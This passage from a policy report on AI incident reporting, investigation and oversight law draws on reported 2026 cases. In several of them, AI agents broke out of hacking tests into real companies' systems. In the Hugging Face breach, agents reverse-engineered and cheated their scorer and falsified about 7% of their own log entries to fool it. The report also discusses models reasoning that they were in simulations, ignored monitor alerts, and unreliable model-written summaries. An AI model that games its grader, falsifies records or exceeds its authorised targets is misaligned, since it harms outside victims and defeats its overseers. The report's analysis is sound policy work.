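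Anthropic would have qualified for protection under the ten-day rule for the three break-ins it found in late July 2026, because it publicly disclosed them within a week of starting its search. OpenAI could have gained protection for the suspicious test run of 27 June by reporting it, but the exclusion for repeated failures might well have removed protection for the later break-in at Hugging Face. These rules would have given OpenAI a reason to report early and a stronger reason to make sure its fix worked.

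The main objection is that a safe harbour would shield companies from liability they deserve. The advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) made this case against a Senate proposal on cyber liability in *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*. The objection is stronger in the United States because the Trump administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). If lawsuits replace detailed rules, a safe harbour that blocks those lawsuits would leave companies little reason to be careful.

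Companies also exploit exemptions. Some state breach laws excused companies from reporting the theft of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13% in states that closed this loophole, according to the same research on breach laws. A developer might likewise report a near miss mainly to get protection before a victim noticed it.

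Keeping the report out of court while leaving the developer liable for the incident itself would meet much of the objection. Victims could still sue over a break-in and use the developer's logs, emails and witnesses, but not the developer's admission of its mistake to the safety office. US law already treats the NTSB's accident reports in roughly this way. A victim might still have trouble proving a case that the report would have made easy to prove.

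It is also unclear how much liability a safe harbour could spare developers. The federal computer-crime law requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and Fischer and Presta conclude that companies mostly bear no responsibility when their agents break out and hack. Civil negligence claims may be more likely to succeed, but a developer that expects no penalty has little reason to report a near miss in exchange for protection. A voluntary safe harbour might therefore attract few reports unless lawmakers also required developers to report some near misses.

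The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already protects companies from lawsuits when they share technical signs of an attack, such as malicious code, in the way the act prescribes. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend these protections through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups want cyber threat-sharing law renewed through defense authorization bill*). The act could protect a developer that shared the code its agent used in a break-in, but it would be much less likely to protect an explanation of why staff had ignored an alert.

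The White House has moved in the same direction, but accounts differ on who would benefit from the 12 months of leniency that its AI task force proposed in November. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), the leniency is for companies that suffer AI-driven attacks. An unnamed official quoted in a Chinese news report, 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), described it as an incentive for AI developers. The difference matters because protecting a victim like Hugging Face would give OpenAI no incentive to report.

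On 7 December the administration told regulators to review their policies and encourage voluntary sharing of cybersecurity information (Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*). Agencies have yet to decide what protection, if any, to offer.

### Why a company differs from a pilot

A pilot who reports to ASRS protects their own licence and career, and can file without the airline's permission. A developer's report would go through managers and lawyers, who would also consider customers, investors and lawsuits, so a promise to waive a $1 million fine might not matter much to a company worried about losing a large contract.

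Anonymity is also harder to provide. Removing a pilot's name works because thousands of similar flights take off every day, but only a handful of companies train the most capable models. If a report had said that a developer's model entered three companies during a contractor's test, anyone who compared it with the news would have identified Google fairly quickly.

Individual staff could use a system closer to ASRS. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of aviation workers. An AI equivalent could let an engineer describe an ignored alert without asking the company's lawyers, and officials could compare that account with the company's. Fear of reprisal often stops people from reporting even when a system is anonymous, so those who use it would need legal protection.

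### Whistleblower protection in the three states

California's SB 53 protects some employees who report near misses. A frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for disclosing certain dangers or violations, or use a contract to prevent the disclosure. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the act.

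Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to the person who raised a concern. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and, if successful, recover legal fees. Once the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure.

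SB 53 protects whistleblowers only if they are employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A network engineer who came across an agent's message board might not qualify. The vetoed SB 1047 would also have protected contractors and unpaid advisers. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, San Francisco Public Press, 2025) reported that late amendments to SB 53 had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted.

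The act also limits who may receive a protected disclosure. An employee can go to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem. The list leaves out journalists and the Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives the incident reports.

These limits matter most for near misses. Suppose a safety researcher sees a test agent enter a real company's network and leave without taking anything. The developer has probably broken no reporting rule, and the researcher may struggle to connect the event to a risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so it is doubtful that the act would protect them. California's general whistleblower law could help if the researcher reasonably believed the company had broken some other law.

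Employees in New York and Illinois can rely on their states' general whistleblower laws, which cover disclosures about illegal conduct and about substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. New York's law also covers former employees and independent contractors. Neither law was written for AI, so an employee would have to persuade a court that a harmless break-in revealed such a danger. A statute that expressly protected good-faith reports of near misses would remove that doubt.

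### Open models and smaller agents

All of these proposals assume that a large developer can see what its agents do. Matias and Zhang, writing for Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, argue that this assumption leaves out much of the risk. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, where the developer cannot see incidents. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running locally could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads between devices.

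Agents are also spreading quickly. Matias and Zhang report that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and that half of the downloaded agents were designed to work in unconstrained environments. Most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer. A threshold based on the computing power used in training doesn't account for what an agent can access or do, even though a small model with access to a company's payments could do more damage than a frontier model that only answers questions.

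They would judge risk by an agent's autonomy, its tools and where people use it, and collect reports from the whole supply chain. For a worm built on an open model, reports could come from the firm hosting the model, the business that deployed the agent and the owners of the infected machines. They also want standards for documenting conflicts of interest.

The known incidents of 2026 mostly involved large developers, but this is weak evidence that smaller agents are safe. Anthropic could search hundreds of millions of transcripts, while a small business running a downloaded agent may keep no logs. Requiring every such business to report would be expensive and would probably produce many poor reports. A voluntary channel would cost much less, but a criminal who released a worm would never use it, so officials would have to learn about that attack from its victims.

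## Independent investigation of AI incidents

Officials learn from an incident report that something went wrong, but finding out why usually takes an investigation. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) pointed out that the state AI laws do not specify what investigation must follow a report. In 2026, US developers therefore decided for themselves whether to investigate an incident, which questions to ask and whether to let outsiders take part.

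### Four tests of independence

An investigation's independence depends partly on who chooses the investigator, who pays, who controls access to the evidence, and who decides what to publish.

| Type of inquiry | Who chooses | Who pays | Who controls the evidence | Who decides what to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own review | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Hired firm | Developer | Developer | Developer | Usually the developer |
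| Evaluator with voluntary access | Developer, by invitation | Varies; METR takes no payment | Developer | Evaluator, within agreed terms |
| Public board such as the NTSB | The law | Taxpayers | Board, through subpoenas | Board |

The four tests measure how much a reader has to take on trust. An inquiry can fail them and still be honest, as the unflattering report that Cruise commissioned from Quinn Emanuel showed. The NTSB passes all four, but it missed things when it relied on Boeing to search its own files.

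Control of the evidence probably matters most for AI, because the developer holds most of the logs. Even an unpaid investigator who can publish freely will give an incomplete account if the developer chooses the dates, documents and questions.

### OpenAI's report and the six-day outside inquiry

OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face breach, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on 26 August 2026. The company said it aimed to reconstruct what the agents did, understand why its safeguards failed and prevent a repeat. It brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings.

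OpenAI found that it had missed warnings and that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI also tested the models with the software and instructions that ChatGPT uses and said, in a passage quoted by CyberScoop, that these could make the models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. Security specialists cited in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) thought the 37-page report left open what standards, controls and governance the industry should adopt.

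On the same day, three outside researchers published their own findings. Two were from METR and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of their work in unusual detail. They took no payment, although OpenAI gave them roughly $400,000 worth of free model use. OpenAI limited the period they could examine to 26 June to 13 July and could redact anything that was not already public. The researchers were free to disclose these terms, and they said their report notes any redaction that was important to their conclusions.

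The investigators first spent two days at OpenAI's offices, where they had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total. By the last visit they had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. The extra data led them to expand and revise their report significantly, so a report based only on the first visit would have been weaker. OpenAI deserves credit for granting the extra access, but it could have refused.

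The outside team changed the explanation of the attack. The agents had seemed to be after the answers to their exercises, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer, the program that marks the exercises, worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any exercise, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. As the researchers understand it, OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents already had a working cheat when they attacked Hugging Face.

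The same belief led agents to tamper with their own records. About 7% of transcripts contained falsified entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. All cases the researchers found were small tests, and the reasoning they saw was about fooling the scorer, not people. That reasoning is relevant to California's deception category, but a developer would not have had to include it in a four-item incident report.

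The inquiry had serious limits. Most transcripts were too long to read in the time available, so the researchers had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, search and summarise them. The researchers caught these agents making mistakes, including a summary that did not make clear that one agent's code submission was malicious, and could not rule out that Sol had lied to them. They also could not run the research model behind most of the attack; OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model.

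OpenAI excluded its safeguards, its response and its planned fixes from the inquiry. The researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. The public therefore has an outside account of what the agents did, but only OpenAI's account of why staff let the June test run continue.

METR had published a list of questions that such an investigation should answer. The investigation left out three: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The first question soon proved important, because a broader investigation might have found the RubyGems attack before other researchers did.

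### Anthropic's assessment of its own models

Anthropic's September assessment of its four break-ins fails all four tests because Anthropic's own staff did the work and decided what to publish. It also investigated more thoroughly than the other inquiry why the models behaved as they did, partly because Anthropic could still run experiments on them.

Staff first read the models' actions and written reasoning. They then reran the models from chosen points in the original transcripts, changing the evidence to see whether the models would act differently. They also questioned the models and examined their internal activity.

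Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5, shown the same outputs without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise that the systems were real. Anthropic took this as evidence that the model's reasoning had become biased during the task.

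Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The two models might therefore need different fixes, and readers could not have learned this from an incident report that recorded only that Claude had entered an outside system.

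Anthropic also built a replica of a hacking exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result means for real systems.

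Anthropic did not find a single root cause in its training. It examined the fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, in much less depth than the others. The assessment focused on the models rather than on how Anthropic and Irregular came to leave the tests connected to the internet.

Anthropic published the full Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check Anthropic's interpretation of that case. It also signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents. The initial term was eight weeks, compared with six days at OpenAI. METR could see transcripts from outside the incident period, and staff could share confidential information with it. Preparing for the investigation led Anthropic to discover the fourth break-in before METR had reported anything.

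### What METR's reviews added

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models. These reviews show what an outsider can learn from unpublished evidence, although they are not incident investigations.

Anthropic argued in its August 2026 report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

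The METR team read the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public. Those examples led the team to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could tell the public this without publishing the examples, which is a good reason to give outsiders confidential access even when a company has sound reasons for secrecy.

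This was a light review based only on Anthropic's report, and the company could have vetoed it. Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they did not change any conclusions. Veto power still makes the published reviews harder to interpret, because readers cannot know whether a harsher one was blocked.

METR had much more access for its next review, including extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material.

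On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic gave up its veto and can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and details of model design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

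Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank regulators placing examiners inside the largest banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejected that comparison in September, arguing that METR has too few staff and is too close to the industry, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of them.

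The objection about authority is the most damaging. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the firm they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. But an evaluator that needs the company's permission for access still depends on it to do its work, whereas bank examiners have access by law. Anthropic could end its arrangement with METR when it most needed scrutiny. Gyges's criticism does not make METR's findings wrong, and METR has published several that were unwelcome to Anthropic.

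### Why an audit is not an investigation

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework that a monitor will watch every hacking test. An auditor checks 50 tests, finds a monitor running in each, and passes the company. In one of those tests, the monitor raised an alert, the engineer on duty let the test continue, and an agent later broke into a hospital's computer systems. The audit was still correct, because the company had kept its promise. An investigator would start with the break-in and ask why the engineer ignored the alert, whether earlier alerts had been false, and who had the power to stop the test.

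From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent auditor check every year whether they followed their own frameworks. The audit does not judge whether a model's safeguards are adequate, according to NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026). Some developers' frameworks are also too vague to audit. *Show Your Work* quotes a commitment that begins "we may also solicit external expert input", which a company could hardly break.

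Industry groups including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress opposed the Illinois requirement because certified auditors, auditing methods and agreed safety standards did not yet exist. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill. The objection has some merit, but the requirement is delayed until 2028, which gives auditors time to develop methods, and checking whether a company kept its own written promises is easier than judging whether a model is safe. New York dropped a similar requirement from its act during negotiations.

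California's legislature passed two AI audit bills, AB 1405 and SB 813, in August 2026, and Governor Newsom signed both in September. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes them as creating a state-recognised system for auditing AI, including independent verification organisations. The law firm counts California as the third state with such a law, after Connecticut and Virginia. Its summary does not mention inquiries into particular incidents. The system could still help with later investigations, because after a break-in the state could call on organisations it had already recognised as qualified.

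### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's September brief, by Zaheed Kara, makes the most direct proposal for compulsory investigations. It recommends that lawmakers:

1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses
2. cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
4. require more reliable ways of identifying whose agent was responsible
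5. specify what data developers must preserve
6. pilot safe harbours that encourage early, candid reports
7. require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out and share the lessons across the industry

The recommendations depend on one another. Investigators cannot examine an incident that nobody has reported, and they will learn little if the developer has deleted the logs. With better identification, Hugging Face would have known sooner whose agents had attacked it. Sharing lessons would fill a gap in Europe too. According to GovAI, the rules there require neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing with other developers.

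The phrase "sufficiently serious" is hard to define. A workable rule could require an investigation whenever an agent enters another organisation's systems without permission and either causes substantial damage or defeats a control meant to contain it. This rule would clearly cover the Hugging Face breach but would not cover Claude's incomplete visa applications. A regulator could also order an investigation of a less serious incident if it resembled earlier ones.

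### The case for compulsory investigations

Investigations are most valuable when other developers can learn from an incident, and the 2026 cases suggest that they can. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually been given impossible exercises. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its targets cannot be exploited in the intended way. The early Claude Opus 4.6, which could not abort its task, and Trajectory Labs' agents, which had an impossible task, also targeted outside systems. Three cases do not prove a common cause, but an investigator with access to all three developers' or testers' records could check for one and warn others who run such tests.

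Companies can sometimes find the causes of incidents without being forced to. Anthropic, for example, voluntarily withdrew its first explanation and published a less flattering one. But Google and Meta disclosed much less about their models' break-ins. Developers that investigate thoroughly and publish the results attract more criticism than those that say little, so a voluntary system penalises the more open companies.

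Outsiders are less certain to find causes that a company missed. The METR and Redwood team corrected the account of the agents' motives, but it could not study the training that shaped those motives. Anthropic could study its own training and still found no root cause. An independent investigator would be more likely to succeed on questions about people and management, such as who saw an alert and what they did next. Those questions require less new science, and the company has the most to lose from the answers.

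The outside team itself provided the best evidence that access should be compulsory. Wijk and colleagues wrote that METR's work relies on good relationships with companies. They knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions and deserve credit for admitting the pressure. But the pressure exists only because developers can refuse access, so a legal requirement to grant it would remove the pressure.

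### What compulsory investigations would cost

Few people have the expertise to investigate AI incidents. METR had six people working inside Anthropic in October, and three researchers needed six days and extensive help from AI to study one week of activity at OpenAI. Nobody could staff dozens of such inquiries a year. A board could reserve full investigations for a few of the worst cases, as the NTSB does, and borrow specialists from other developers, universities and security firms. It should also avoid relying only on models from the company under investigation to analyze the evidence. Using a rival's model would raise a confidentiality problem, so the board might need to run models on its own machines.

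Computing is also expensive. If a six-day inquiry uses about $400,000 of computing, ten similar inquiries a year would cost roughly $4 million before the board paid anyone. That is a lot for a small state office but little for companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue.

Security details are easier to manage. OpenAI let outsiders read unredacted transcripts, and the published report left out some sensitive material without losing its main findings. But OpenAI redacted some context about how it trained and used the research model, which could bear on the incident's cause. A law could limit redactions to listed categories and let investigators say when a redaction weakened a conclusion, much as Anthropic's new terms do.

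A company can repair its systems during an investigation if it copies the evidence first, which addresses the reasonable worry that investigations would delay repairs. The outside inquiry at OpenAI took four weeks from agreement to publication, far less than the NTSB's 18 months on the Alaska Airlines accident. A compulsory inquiry that also covered management decisions would take longer, but investigators could publish urgent warnings before they finished.

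Legal exposure is the hardest problem. The researchers at OpenAI found staff willing to talk, but the same staff might say much less if prosecutors or a victim's lawyers could use their answers. Barring investigators' reports from damages lawsuits, as Congress did with NTSB reports, would remove part of the risk. Some employees would still want a lawyer present. A compulsory inquiry might get more documents than a voluntary one but fewer candid conversations.

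### Who should investigate?

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposed an independent agency to find the root causes of significant AI incidents and recommend safety measures. The idea comes partly from transport, where investigative boards already do this. Lawmakers could instead give the job to an existing agency or to accredited private investigators.

| | New federal board | Existing agency | Accredited private investigators |
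|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the investigator | The law | The law | Should be the state, not the developer |
| Who pays | Taxpayers or a levy | Taxpayers or a levy | Should be a levy on developers |
| Access to evidence | Strong, if Congress grants subpoena powers | Depends on the agency's powers | Needs a law or a public body behind it |
| Control of publication | Board | Agency, perhaps under political pressure | Investigator, under rules set by the state |
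| Main advantage | Separate from the regulator | Can start sooner | Can use people who already do this work |
| Main weakness | Slow to create, with few cases at first | May have to judge its own rules | May depend on developers for other business |

A new federal board would do best on the four tests, but creating one would require an act of Congress, and the president could probably remove its members. It might also struggle to keep skilled staff busy if only a few incidents a year justified a full inquiry. Congress could reduce that problem by having the board use the time between major cases to study patterns in near misses.

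Using an existing agency would avoid some of the start-up costs of a new one. NIST and CISA, for instance, helped write the federal practices for agent incidents and know the subject. But if a developer followed those practices and an agent escaped anyway, the same agencies would have to consider whether their own advice was at fault. The NRC had this difficulty after Davis-Besse. A government body that tests models could also cause an incident itself, as AISI did in July, and would then need someone else to investigate.

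Accredited private investigators are probably the quickest option for a state, and California's new verification system may supply some of them. If developers could choose and pay their own investigators, firms would have a reason to be lenient to win the next contract. To keep investigators independent, the state should assign one to each case, pay them from a common fund and bar firms from investigating their recent clients. New York already charges large developers for the office that administers its act. The state would also have to use its own legal powers to support the investigator, because accreditation alone would not oblige a developer to hand over its logs.

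## Government access to companies, staff and models

An investigator with no legal powers, like the outside researchers at OpenAI, can examine only what the developer agrees to show. Government officials are limited in the same way unless a statute lets them compel a company to cooperate.

### Six kinds of access

"Access" can mean any of six powers, and lawmakers can grant one without the others.

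| Power | What it could show that a written report would not | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Demand documents | Who saw an alert, what they wrote to each other and why a test continued | The company searches its own files |
| Question staff under oath | Decisions nobody wrote down, and whether two people's accounts agree | Witnesses can refuse to incriminate themselves |
| Inspect premises and systems | Whether a test machine really has no route to the internet | Staff may have changed the system since the incident |
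| Query the model | Whether it behaves the same way on similar tasks | Its explanations of its own behaviour are unreliable |
| Rerun the event | Which instruction or clue changed what the agent did | Needs the same model version, prompts and tools |
| Order a pause | Whether the harmful activity stops when the model does | May also cut off customers |

These powers let officials check a company's report. According to OpenAI, on-call staff advised on 27 June 2026 that the suspicious ExploitGym run did not need to stop. An office that just receives reports would have only that account. If it could demand documents and sworn testimony, it could read the staff's messages to see whether anyone had disagreed. It could also ask the engineers how many earlier alerts had been false, and whether the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, less than two weeks away, had affected their advice.

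Testimony also helps officials find documents. The NTSB did not know about Boeing's study of overheating fuel tanks, so it could not ask for the study by name. An employee who remembers a document can tell investigators that it exists.

Officials who visit a developer's offices might learn little, because its logs and models may be stored on rented servers in another state. They would learn more from a user account on the company's internal systems, like the one Anthropic gave METR's researchers. If a law let officials enter "premises" but didn't mention computer systems, they could miss most of the evidence.

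An investigator can put a model through the same situation again, as Anthropic did after its break-ins. Aviation has no real equivalent, because investigators can't repeat a crash with the same plane.

Rerunning a test once proves little, because a model can act differently each time. Suppose an agent attacks an outside system in 1% of runs. An investigator who reruns the test 20 times has about an 82% chance of seeing no attack (0.99²⁰). With 300 runs, that chance falls to about 5%. Officials would therefore need a lot of computing power, or a law requiring the developer to provide it.

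A pause protects people while officials investigate, and it can produce evidence. If attacks continue after the developer has shut a model down, another model or a stolen copy may be responsible. But a pause is possible only if the developer can stop the model. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

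### What state officials can already do

None of the three state AI laws expressly gives any of these six powers to the office that receives incident reports. General investigative law provides some of them, mostly to attorneys general.

California's Government Code lets the head of a state department investigate matters within the department's jurisdiction, inspect records, and subpoena documents and witnesses. The Attorney General, who heads the state's Department of Justice, can use this power before bringing a case. The Office of Emergency Services might also claim this power, since SB 53 requires it to review incident reports. A developer could object that reviewing a report is not investigating it, and that SB 53 leaves enforcement to the Attorney General.

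New York's Attorney General can subpoena documents and testimony when investigating repeated or persistent fraud or illegality by a business. The Department of Financial Services can also issue subpoenas under the state's financial laws, but it is unclear whether that power covers AI incidents, because the RAISE Act is part of the General Business Law.

The new office inside the department has one limited power of its own. According to Davis Polk (2026), a law firm, large developers must file a disclosure statement that names a contact for the office's inquiries, and the office can require additional information in the statement. A developer that fails to keep its statement current and accurate can face a penalty of $1,000 a day, but the act sets no such penalty for ignoring a question about an incident.

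Illinois's consumer-fraud statute lets the Attorney General demand records and examine people under oath about suspected deception. The Attorney General also receives incident reports directly, so could compare a developer's report with the developer's public statements. The emergency management agency also receives the reports but has only a duty to review them.

Attorneys general mostly use these powers to investigate suspected violations of law, and few of the 2026 incidents clearly violated a frontier AI law. California treated the Hugging Face breach as below its reporting threshold, so its Attorney General had no obvious reporting failure to investigate. The Attorney General could still have asked whether OpenAI had broken its own safety framework, because doing so would have violated the law.

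A subpoena normally requires a company to hand over evidence it already has, not to run new experiments, so no official in the three states has a clear power to query a model or rerun an event. To pause a model, an attorney general would generally have to persuade a judge that the company was breaking the law, and showing that the model was dangerous might not be enough.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

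The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has gone further than any state office in demanding evidence about the 2026 incidents. It began its inquiry that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas more than 50 pages long on 14 October. The subpoenas asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies.

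On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name them (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The agency also plans to send demands to third-party AI organisations. If these organisations include a testing contractor such as Irregular, the FTC could compare the contractor's records with the developers'.

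The inquiry rests on the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The act lets the FTC issue a civil investigative demand without a judge's approval. The demand requires a person or company to produce documents, answer written questions or testify under oath. The recipient can ask the agency to narrow or withdraw the demand, and if the recipient still refuses to comply, the FTC must ask a federal court to enforce it.

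Investigators in an inquiry like this can obtain the right evidence and still address the wrong question for safety purposes. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. OpenAI never released the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and the main victim was a company. If OpenAI had told its customers nothing about how it isolated its tests, a badly isolated test would not have deceived them, even though a safety investigator would want to know about that isolation first.

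The FTC also gathers this evidence for a possible lawsuit, so employees have good reason to say as little as they can. The agency does not have to publish a finding on what caused an incident, and it may end the inquiry by suing, settling or closing it without an announcement. A settlement could lead to longer-term access, though. The FTC's data-security settlements have often lasted 20 years and required regular outside assessments of the company.

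### Three bills in Congress

The three broader bills pending in Congress in early December 2026 would each put the new AI regulator in the Commerce Department.

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three proposals. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy released the SAFE AI Act as a discussion draft on 2 December. Maloy is its only Republican backer.

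| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators based inside companies |
| Main control | Evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards |
| Power to stop a model | Government can block dangerous models | Government can refuse approval | Commerce Secretary can block release and issue emergency orders |
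| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the clearest reporting terms, though the revision may have changed them. It used California's four categories of critical safety incident but removed the requirement of death or injury for unauthorised access to a model's weights and for loss of control. The Hugging Face breach would very probably have counted. Developers would have had 72 hours to report an incident.

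Yet the July text gave the official who received these reports no subpoena power. It relied instead on government-licensed private organisations to assess the very largest developers. These organisations would also have checked whether developers had corrected the weaknesses found in the assessments, rather than relying on the developers' own reports. State attorneys general could have opted in to receive certain reports and referrals.

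The SAFE AI Act would also require incident reports, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the three bills describes no incident-reporting terms in the MONITOR Act. That act relies mainly on approval before release, which could miss incidents involving unreleased models, such as the Hugging Face incident.

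The SAFE AI draft proposes the broadest access. Its evaluators would work inside companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants, and would test models before internal use as well as before public release. For them to investigate incidents too, the final bill would need to let them read incident logs and question the staff involved. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A company like Hugging Face could then sue and obtain evidence through the court.

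The bills' emergency powers would suit few of the known incidents. Under the July version of FRONTIER, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, defined by the same casualty and damage thresholds as in California. Jacobs said SAFE's emergency power was for "serious and immediate danger". An official might reasonably have hesitated to use either power in response to a break-in at a software host.

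July's FRONTIER Act would also have overridden state laws on incident reporting, outside audits and risk disclosures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank that supported the bill. This would have displaced much of the three state laws. In September, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups urged the Senate to make independent audits mandatory and to let states go beyond federal rules. All three current bills would leave stronger state laws in force.

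Any bill that the present Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will expire. Sponsors would have to reintroduce their bills in the new Congress, which Democrats will control. Most of SAFE's measures would start 18 months after it became law, so if the president signed it on 1 March 2027, they would begin in September 2028. The emergency orders would be available almost at once.

### Objections and safeguards

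The technology industry's main objection is that its secrets could get out. The trade group NetChoice said the "aggressive auditing regime and data-sharing requirements" in an earlier version of FRONTIER could endanger trade secrets and private records, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. This is a stronger argument against publishing the evidence than against showing it to officials in confidence. FRONTIER's July text would have required a secure system for submitting assessments and a process for protecting trade secrets. It would also have let the regulator set standards for justifying redactions, making it harder for a company to withhold an embarrassing email by calling it a trade secret.

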